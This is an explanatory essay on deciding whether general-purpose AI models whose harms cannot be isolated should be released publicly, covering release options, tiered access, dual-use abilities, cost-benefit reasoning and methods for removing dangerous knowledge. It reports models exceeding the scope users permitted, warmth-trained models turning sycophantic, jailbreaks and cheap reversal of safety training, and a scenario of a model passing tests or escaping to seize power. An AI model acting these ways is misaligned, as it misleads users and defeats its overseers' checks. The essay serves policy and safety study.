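# Deciding whether a general-purpose AI model is fit for public release when its harms cannot be isolated

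## General-purpose models, ways of releasing them, and harms that cannot be isolated

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and its developer did not build it for any single stated use. For example, people use the same large language model, through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, to draft letters, write software, understand a diagnosis and keep them company. Once a developer has trained such a model, it has to decide who may use it. General release means making the model available to anyone who signs up or pays, without vetting. The decision is hard when the model has an inseparable harm, which is a harm the developer cannot remove or block with available methods without making the model much less useful. Some people think a developer should not put such a model on general release at all. Others would restrict parts of it to certain users, or release it in stages.

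### Why there is no intended use to judge against

Most products are sold for a particular purpose. An inspector can check whether a power drill bores holes without injuring its user. A drug regulator weighs a medicine's side effects against its benefit for a specific illness in a specific group of patients. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a study of how governments might keep official lists of AI models, cites several registries that require makers to state a product's purpose, including the US registers of medical devices and pesticides and the EU register of chemicals. A regulator who knows a product's purpose knows which benefit to weigh against the harm, who will be exposed to it, and what to test.

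A system that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan learns from past loans, and an evaluator can test it on other past loans held back from training. The test has an obvious target, it covers the situations in which a bank will use the system, and a second evaluator can repeat it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of this holds for general-purpose models. A language model learns by filling in missing words across a vast body of text, which gives it a broad ability to handle language but no single task to score it on. Evaluators rely instead on benchmarks, standard sets of questions meant to measure things like reasoning. The paper calls the link between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

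A developer could still state a use. *AI Model Registries* gives the example of generating strings of text in response to prompts. That description is useful for a register, but it applies to every language model, so it gives a regulator nothing to assess. How general a system looks also depends on how its use is described, as *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) observes. A system looks very general if its use is described broadly, as "social media", but hardly general at all if it is described narrowly, as predicting the next word. The paper instead counts the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, defining a general-purpose model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

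Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should write rules for particular uses and their effects, and mostly avoid regulating the model itself. This advice is sensible for a hiring tool or a legal assistant built on top of a model. But the developer still has to make a decision about the whole model, because it is released before most of its uses exist.

### The range of release options

Developers can release a model to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose every component anyone can download. Five options matter when deciding on public release.

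The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's own staff use the model. Even this carries some risk. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Anthropic describes the review in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

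Release to vetted partners goes a step further, with the developer choosing the organisations and setting the terms of use. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

Staged release widens access in steps, with the option to stop between them. It is more a schedule than a level of access. A developer might admit more users at each step or publish successively larger versions of a model. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers, then offering access through a service, and publishing the model itself last. Pauses between steps allow time to watch what users do and study possible harms. Solaiman estimates that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

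In a general release through a service, anyone can use the model, but it stays on computers the developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access through the interface it provides.

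The most open option considered here is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". The developer cannot recall copies once they spread, and it cannot rely on a licence to control their use. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's open models, although the licence forbade it. Developers can limit downloads to approved researchers, but a single leak undoes the limit. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

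A developer can reverse any form of release except open weights. A staged release is reversible until it reaches that step. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it. Withdrawing a model gives the developer back control of access, but users will still know about any software flaws they have already found with the model's help. The model's abilities may also remain available elsewhere, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

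Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one behind an interface. A developer that keeps a model to itself is also choosing who benefits from it, and Solaiman warns that closed release concentrates power in the few companies able to build these systems.

### Limits on who gets what

A developer that offers a model as a service can use tiered access, which gives different groups of users different abilities of the same model, usually after vetting. For example, OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for what the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls "trusted defenders", and let the public use the rest. In practice, the company sets the tiers and vets users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators do this instead, with tiers based on people's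 purposes, from learning to frontier work.

Age gating limits a product or feature by the user's age. The user may state their age, or the company may estimate it from behaviour or verify it, for example with an identity document. OpenAI applies tighter limits on sexual and gory content in ChatGPT to users it believes may be under 18. Both tiered access and age gating depend on an account that someone can check, so neither works once the model's weights are public.

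Both also depend on safeguards, which are measures that make harmful use or conduct less likely. Clifford's survey *Preventing AI Misuse* lists several, including further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, removal of harmful material from the training data, and monitoring that lets a company warn or ban a user. Current services rely heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag those that may be harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, and a harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive. To make false positives less disruptive, some companies use a fallback, which means passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as a scene in a play.

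Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Whether a safeguard is worth its false positives depends partly on this risk. If a search engine returns the same instructions as a chatbot, blocking them in the chatbot achieves little.

### Three kinds of inseparable harm

Some skills serve both attack and defence. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same work whether the person means to repair it or break in through it, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to both sides. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview from the public, citing the "inherently dual-use nature" of the model's abilities. (Dual use means that the same ability or answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends.) The same problem arises in biology. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described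 a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such viruses to carry treatment into cells, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not trained its models for the task, yet they beat specialised protein models. Abilities that arise unplanned, as part of a general gain in reasoning, are hard to remove.

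A model may not be equally good at the helpful and harmful uses of a skill. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which require a chain of further steps. Those steps give safeguards a chance to catch misuse. OpenAI expects that the defenders' advantage may shrink as models improve.

Other harms come from a trait, a general tendency in how the model behaves, such as warmth. A kind, encouraging manner comforts people, but it can also lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five language models on conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same, then asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions. The warm models gave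 wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, those versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the errors. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer checking only those could miss the problem.

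Persistence is another such trait. A model that works for hours on a programming task has to keep going when something fails, but the same tendency can make it exceed a limit its user set. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security tools, OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater persistence. Vetting users does little to prevent such harm, because an engineer with a legitimate task can still lose files to an overly persistent model, just as a flattering model can mislead a well-meaning person.

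The same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Advice on fasting for three days may be harmless to a healthy adult but very harmful to someone with an eating disorder. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann (2025) had evaluators rate identical answers with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when evaluators knew those circumstances. Adding the details that users said they would disclose to the prompts did not close the gap, and neither did adding the details that professionals considered relevant to safety. These are ratings of risk, not counts of injuries, but they suggest that a developer cannot determine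 whether a model's answers are safe by inspecting the answers alone or by relying on users to describe their circumstances.

The kinds overlap. Warmth is a trait, and its cost in accuracy was highest for people who said they were sad.

### Inseparable in principle and inseparable today

A harm can be "inseparable" in two senses. It is inseparable in principle when the same thing is both useful and harmful, so that no better method could separate the two. For example, an engineer needs a precise description of an unrepaired software flaw to fix it, and an intruder needs the same description to get in, so a developer can only choose who receives it. A harm is inseparable with today's methods when nobody yet knows how to remove it without unacceptable drawbacks, though better training or classifiers might change that.

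Traits look more like the second case. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", so training could still achieve both. Persistence has already changed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public service, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Some of the old trade-off remains. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that Astra is more likely to ask questions and so may stop where a user expected it to continue, though this is much less harmful than attacking the wrong target.

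Refusals have improved in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model handles dangerous requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones, although a developer might have expected a trade-off between the two. The model can also apply a stricter standard to users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk. This changes who gets dual-use answers without making the answers themselves any less dual-use.

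Developers can also block an ability without removing it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to selected partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The hacking skill is still in the weights of both, but Fable 5 uses classifiers to block users' access to it. This can work well as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. When the weights are published, Clifford notes, users can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code. In one study, researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. A developer that can isolate a harm while hosting a model may therefore be unable to do so once it publishes the weights.

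The distinction also affects how long to withhold a model. Clifford suggests that it may be irresponsible to release a sufficiently dangerous model until methods for preventing misuse become more reliable. But waiting for a better filter will not help if the harm is inseparable in principle, though the delay may still give defenders a chance to repair what the model can break.

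## The argument for refusing general release, and the main replies

The argument against giving such a model to everyone has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can cause serious harm.
2. Nobody can separate that harm from the model's legitimate uses.
3. The harm falls partly on people who never agreed to run the risk.
4. A developer should not supply a product like that to everyone.
5. The developer should therefore refuse general release.

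The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a critic must reject at least one of them. The conclusion still allows internal use, release to vetted partners or tiered access.

### Who holds versions of the argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres make a version of the argument based on testing. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that nobody can write the test such a system would have to pass, because it has no stated use. They urge researchers to work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Much of the paper traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement, but the point about testing does not depend on that history. Their advice applies before any release decision, because a developer who followed it would never build the model.

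Being unable to test something does not make it dangerous. A participant in the forum discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gave the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod is just as strong whether or not a safety standard for rods exists, but it would be unwise to rely on it without one. Similarly, Gebru and Torres give a reason to doubt a developer's assurances, but they do not show that a particular model will do serious harm. Their argument leads to refusal only if the developer has to prove safety, and the dispute over precaution is largely about who should have the burden of proof.

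Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar view from system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across machines, people and procedures together. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because of what system safety engineers term the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical material to limit what its designers attempt, as steel limits a bridge designer, so companies keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe regards large language models as the extreme case, since even their makers cannot explain much of what happens inside them. Dobbe's practical advice is to use something simpler in many safety-critical settings. This stops short of refusing general release, since a hospital could follow the advice while the same model remained available to everyone else.

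A study of AI in policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), comes closest to the inseparability premise. The developer of a narrow tool, such as one that predicts where crimes will happen, had to define the task, find suitable data and choose a measure of success, and outsiders could inspect those choices. A police force that buys a general-purpose model can skip these steps. The paper concludes that the promise of such models is "inseparable from the collapse of the conditions under which safety was previously achievable", and that better design would not restore those conditions.

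In 2026 a more specific version of the argument, about dangerous abilities, also appeared. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its risks make it abnormal. On that view, governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, although Thompson did not say which products. Leading companies were already restricting their most capable models because of risks in cybersecurity and biology, according to a notice from the research centre CSET describing an April 2026 *TIME* article, *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal*.

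Gebru and Torres object to generality itself, as does Dobbe, so a refusal on their grounds would be permanent, while one based on a single ability, such as breaking into computers, could be temporary.

### Whether a model can be dangerous in itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is often ordinary, and might just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the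 attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

Their biology example follows the same reasoning. A would-be bioterrorist can already find much of the information online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. Most questions a person would ask along the way concern ordinary biology, so a model could be sure of never helping only by refusing all bioengineering questions. Similarly, a model that never wrote a falsehood could still assist a disinformation campaign, because the campaigners could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

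These examples support the premise that harm and use are inseparable. Narayanan and Kapoor still reject the conclusion, because they think the main defences belong outside the model, at the point where an attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Their reply therefore depends largely on whether a comparable defence exists for each harm. Defences against phishing have existed for decades, but a newly discovered flaw in a hospital's software needs a repair that somebody still has to write and install.

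The two authors allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The authors also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but later withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers solve this by refusing all nudity, which limits their products far less than refusing all email would. So a developer can sometimes block a harm without making the product much less useful, even when the model cannot distinguish a good request from a bad one.

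Their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. It therefore does little to address worries about traits such as excessive warmth or persistence.

In a direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw on safety engineering to distinguish two kinds of assessment. Downstream assessment covers a known setting, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Upstream assessment examines a model before anyone has chosen a setting, for example by checking whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Developers decide on general release when almost none of the model's uses have been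 settled, which helps explain why they cannot leave all safety measures to later stages.

Dobbe agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety belongs to a whole system, but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that giving a model to everyone means giving up control of most of what makes it safe. Airlines safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and receive live measurements. Accurate facial recognition can do great harm when used by a government that persecutes a minority. In both cases the outcome depends on the context in which the technology is used. When a model is released to the general public, nobody trains the users or designs that context.

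Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that complex models are hard to test for every condition in which people may use them, and that this is a major reason hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. So the first premise still stands even if safety depends on context, but a developer then has to show whether releasing a particular model to particular people, with the defences that now exist, would cause serious harm.

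### Who bears the harm, and who pays for refusal

People who sign up for a chatbot accept some risk, at least on paper, but its release also puts at risk people who never agreed to it, such as the owner of a computer that a criminal attacks with the chatbot's help. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute this. They write that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, once anyone can produce a realistic video, everyone has to learn that a realistic video is not proof that something happened. They think developers should bear some of this burden because developers collect the profits, but they see no legal tool that would force developers to do so.

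Refusing release can hurt outsiders too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on companies can deprive the broader public of a useful tool in order to stop a few criminals. A small software firm that could have used the model to repair its product did not agree to go without it. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to give harm to outsiders extra weight, but it cannot by itself settle whether to release the model.

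Liability might make refusal less necessary by making whoever causes harm pay for it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) would leave this largely to existing law, under which a person who misuses a tool is responsible and its maker usually is not, unless negligent. That works for ordinary fraud but badly for a disaster, because no individual could pay for the damage. *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict, joint and several liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Victims would then not need to prove carelessness, and could recover the full amount from any one responsible party.

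A strict rule could also backfire. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns that liability may lead companies to delay a model's public release but keep using it internally, where it does less direct harm to outsiders and so leads to fewer claims.

### Whether the public should have powerful general tools

Howard mainly attacks the premise that such products should not go to everyone. No one can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never cause harm. People can use a computer or a pen to make a blackmail threat, yet society lets people own both and punishes those who misuse them. Howard's comparison suggests that a rule against general supply of anything with an inseparable harm would forbid far too much.

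The argument for refusal can survive this objection if it concerns the size of the harm as well as its inseparability, since a pen does not help its owner disable a power grid. But the defender of refusal can then no longer rely on generality alone and has to show how much harm a specific model is likely to add.

Howard also argues that restricting access could concentrate power. To make sure that nobody misuses a model, a company or regulator has to keep the model itself from the public and offer only a narrow service. People inside the company can still use the full model, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, so does their advantage over everyone else. Others will then try to train their own versions or steal one, since a model is only a file of numbers. The most powerful technology could end up in the hands of wealthy companies, governments and thieves, while people who might have used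 it to defend themselves go without it.

This argument supports more openness than general release usually provides. Howard counts ChatGPT as a narrow service and wants powerful models to be open source. Anyone who fully accepts the argument should therefore object to the ordinary chatbot as well as to a refusal to release. Even partial acceptance is a reason to prefer tiered access to refusal, because tiers give more people access to the model's abilities. Publishing the weights would extend that access further, but the developer would lose the control that a hosted service allows.

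Howard also wrote in 2023 that "we have time", citing two forecasters' estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1%. That reassurance now looks weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect slow-moving institutions to limit AI's effects on society, but they also expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

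Both sides can cite historical examples. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The control of nuclear weapons has worked better, though it took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent material and that rivals can match a leading model within months. They worry that a government trying to enforce refusal across the industry would need steadily greater powers, including control over published research.

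That objection applies more to a government ban than to a company's own decision to hold a model back. A company needs no new powers to do so, but its refusal doesn't bind anyone else.

### Whether refusal changes anything if rivals release

Critics of refusal also appeal to marginal risk. They argue that a developer gains little safety by withholding its model if a rival already offers the same dangerous help. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because other tools already did this, but added substantial risk of fake sexual images of real people.

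The result for software needs updating as models improve. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were writing that language models bring real improvements to finding flaws, but that automated tools had been "superhuman" at this work for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

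Their deeper objection is that a restriction gains "a few months" at most. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity this includes paying people who report flaws, and testing the defences of hospitals as well as those of technology companies. In biology it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also protect against harm from rival models and from people using no AI. Kapoor and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call resilience the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

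A few months can still matter if defenders use them to repair important software. The case for relying on resilience also depends on somebody funding it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build it, because the work requires many agencies to cooperate. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to consider the defences that exist now.

Leading developers also contribute to the risk from rivals. AI Futures Notes observes that competitors can use a public model to speed up their research or train their own systems on its answers. An early release may therefore help create the rival models that make the release look harmless. If every company assumes that another will soon release something equally dangerous, none has a reason to wait, even if all would prefer that everyone waited.

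### The cost of keeping the best models inside

*Beware delaying public deployment* comes from writers who take catastrophic risk very seriously. It appeared on AI Futures Notes, a blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". The writers mainly fear misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or AI that serves a handful of people against everyone else.

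In the post's simplified account, a company first uses a new model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor can seize power and is inclined to, the catastrophe happens after the public release, but the earlier model shaped the successor's goals while working inside the company. Testing the successor before release may be too late, because a system capable of taking over may also be capable of passing the tests or escaping. A safety policy aimed only at public release would miss the internal stage, where the problem began.

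Withholding a model may make that stage more dangerous by widening the gap between what a company has and what the public has seen. Outside researchers cannot study the model, politicians do not realise how fast AI is advancing, and fewer people outside the company have access to the model's abilities. According to the post, release to selected partners probably would not solve this, because it would lose most of the benefits of public release. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It also tentatively recommends that companies publicly release models that can fully or nearly automate AI research before using them for that research internally.

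The post discusses the opposing arguments at more length than most advocacy does. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but says the effect over the following years is unclear and that delay is likely to be harmful in the long term. It describes biology as a better candidate for restriction than cybersecurity, because refusing dangerous biological requests hurts defenders less. It says faster AI research by competitors is plausibly the biggest downside of public release, though it suggests that safeguards could block some of this use. It also judged that models at the level of Claude Mythos posed quite a low risk of global catastrophe. A reader who thinks that risk was high would reach a different conclusion about that model.

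*The control paradox*, a forum post, argues more bluntly that a dangerous model open to the public is much better than the same model driving a company's research in secret. It acknowledges that this assumes a better-informed public would make a good outcome more likely. A frightened public might demand careful rules, or it might demand that its own country build the next model first.

If the AI Futures argument is right, the original conclusion is more incomplete than false, because a model too dangerous for the public may also be too dangerous for its developer to use freely.

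### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements affect the choice. Suppose general release would produce $20 billion of benefit a year and carry a yearly probability *p* of a disaster costing $500 billion. Tiered access would keep 60% of the benefit, or $12 billion, and 10% of the risk. Refusal here means that nobody outside the company uses the model, so refusal brings no benefit and, for the moment, no risk.

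The expected value of each option is its benefit minus the probability of disaster times the cost. In billions of dollars a year, general release is worth 20 − 500*p*, tiered access is worth 12 − 50*p*, and refusal is worth 0.

| Yearly probability of disaster under general release | General release | Tiered access | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 3% | 5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 5% | −5 | 9.5 | 0 |
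| 30% | −130 | −3 | 0 |

Refusal beats general release when 500*p* exceeds 20, which happens when *p* is above 4%. Tiered access beats general release at a lower threshold, when *p* is above about 1.8%, because it gives up 8 billion dollars of benefit but avoids 450*p* billion dollars of expected loss. It also beats refusal until 50*p* reaches 12, at a probability of 24%. Between about 1.8% and 24%, tiered access is therefore the best of the three options, and the danger of general release justifies restricting access to the model but not keeping it from everyone.

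That wide range depends on the assumption that tiered access removes 90% of the risk. Vetting might achieve this when the danger comes from criminals whom a company can turn away, but it would achieve much less against a trait that harms well-meaning users. If tiered access kept 60% of the benefit and 60% of the risk, it would be a smaller version of general release and never the best of the three options. General release would be better below 4%, and refusal would be better above it. The choice therefore depends as much on how well a developer can isolate the harm as on how likely the harm is.

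Now suppose that 70% of the risk would exist anyway, because rivals offer similar models. At *p* = 5%, general release has an expected loss of 25 billion dollars, but 17.5 billion of that would occur whatever this developer did. The release adds only 7.5 billion, so its value rises from −5 billion to 12.5 billion dollars. General release is again worth more than tiered access, which adds a tenth as much expected loss, 0.75 billion, and is worth 11.25 billion.

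The lead is narrow, since tiered access would win if rivals accounted for 60% of the risk instead of 70%. The calculation also subtracts the harm that rival models would cause anyway, but counts the whole 20 billion dollars as a benefit of this release. It should subtract the benefit of the rival models too, since people could presumably also use them for good purposes. If 70% of the benefit would exist anyway, general release would add 6 billion dollars of benefit and 7.5 billion of expected loss, making it worse than refusal. Tiered access would be worth 2.85 billion and would win.

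### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no similar record exists for disasters caused by a new kind of model. For the most extreme case, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The size of the loss may be easier to study. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That could produce a better figure than the invented 500 billion dollars, but the developer would still need a rule for acting under uncertainty when reasonable estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 1.8%.

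The sum also gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a bystander and a dollar gained by a user or the company. Someone who thinks bystanders deserve more protection because they never agreed to the risk could count bystanders' losses double. If all the losses fell on bystanders, this would lower the threshold above which refusal beats general release from 4% to 2%, and tiered access would beat general release above about 0.9%.

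The calculation covers a single year, so it leaves out the fact that releasing too early is harder to correct than releasing too late. A company that waits too long loses a year's benefit but can still release the model later. If it releases too early, it can withdraw a hosted service but cannot undo the deaths or thefts that have already happened. Waiting can also reduce *p*. If defenders repaired enough software during a year of tiered access to lower it from 5% to 1%, general release would then be worth 15 billion dollars a year instead of −5 billion. Waiting is therefore most attractive when someone is using the time to prepare.

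Refusal does not bring the risk to zero if the company keeps using the model. A fixed risk from internal use would not change the ranking, because all three options would carry it. But AI Futures Notes argues that withholding a model makes the internal risk larger. If refusal added a 2% yearly chance of the same disaster, it would be worth −10 billion dollars instead of 0. At *p* = 5%, general release is worth −5 billion dollars, so refusal would then be worse. To avoid that added risk, the company would have to limit what its own staff and systems do with the model.

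## How far harmful abilities can be removed or blocked without losing useful ones

The argument for refusing general release depends on the assumption that nobody can separate a model's harm from its legitimate uses. Researchers have tested that assumption by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, by removing it afterwards, and by leaving it in but blocking requests for it. For each method, the developer needs to know how much of the harmful ability remains and how much usefulness the model loses.

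### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on a large collection of text. If the developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions.

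Their filter had two stages. The team first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen", and kept the rest, which made up more than 90% of the documents. They then ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and discarded those that seemed to concern biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

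The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The team then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues warn that 10,000 steps is not very many for someone who already has the computers and the code. They think suitable text would be harder to get, since the WMDP materials cost more than $200,000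 to produce.

These models were weak by current standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer half of the standard WMDP questions, and guessing would get a quarter right. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool, although a person who can find the information that way has less need of the model.

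Filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can reduce this waste by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this approach with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

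At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the grasp of medical text of a model trained with word-level filtering. Removing whole documents instead produced a gap of only about 30 times. The model with word-level filtering scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost nothing measurable in subjects far from medicine, but it did slightly worse in biology. Filtering therefore mainly affects people who work close to the dangerous subject, such as vaccine researchers, who might notice the loss.

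### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to choose the forbidden subjects before training, and retraining a leading model is very expensive. In unlearning, the developer instead trains a finished model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values on text about the forbidden subject and is designed to preserve that activity on other text.

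Unlearning can work well when judged by test scores alone. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that brings scores on hazardous questions close to chance and preserves general knowledge better than more aggressive methods. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop in scores on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on general knowledge or on harmless computing questions.

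But the model often retains the knowledge and only stops showing it. Shilov and colleagues used RMU to remove biology from a small model, then trained the model on biology again. It recovered within 50 steps, while a model trained without articles on biology or neighbouring subjects took 350. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this weakness to training that suppresses knowledge instead of erasing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods also fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to save memory. Both papers propose more durable methods.

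Even changes made without harmful intent can undo this kind of safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. This matters most for downloadable models, because users of a hosted service usually cannot retrain or compress the model.

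### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A third approach is to let the model learn the dangerous subject but try to keep that knowledge in one part of the network. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For articles with other labels, the researchers switched those parameters off, so the model learned to manage without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

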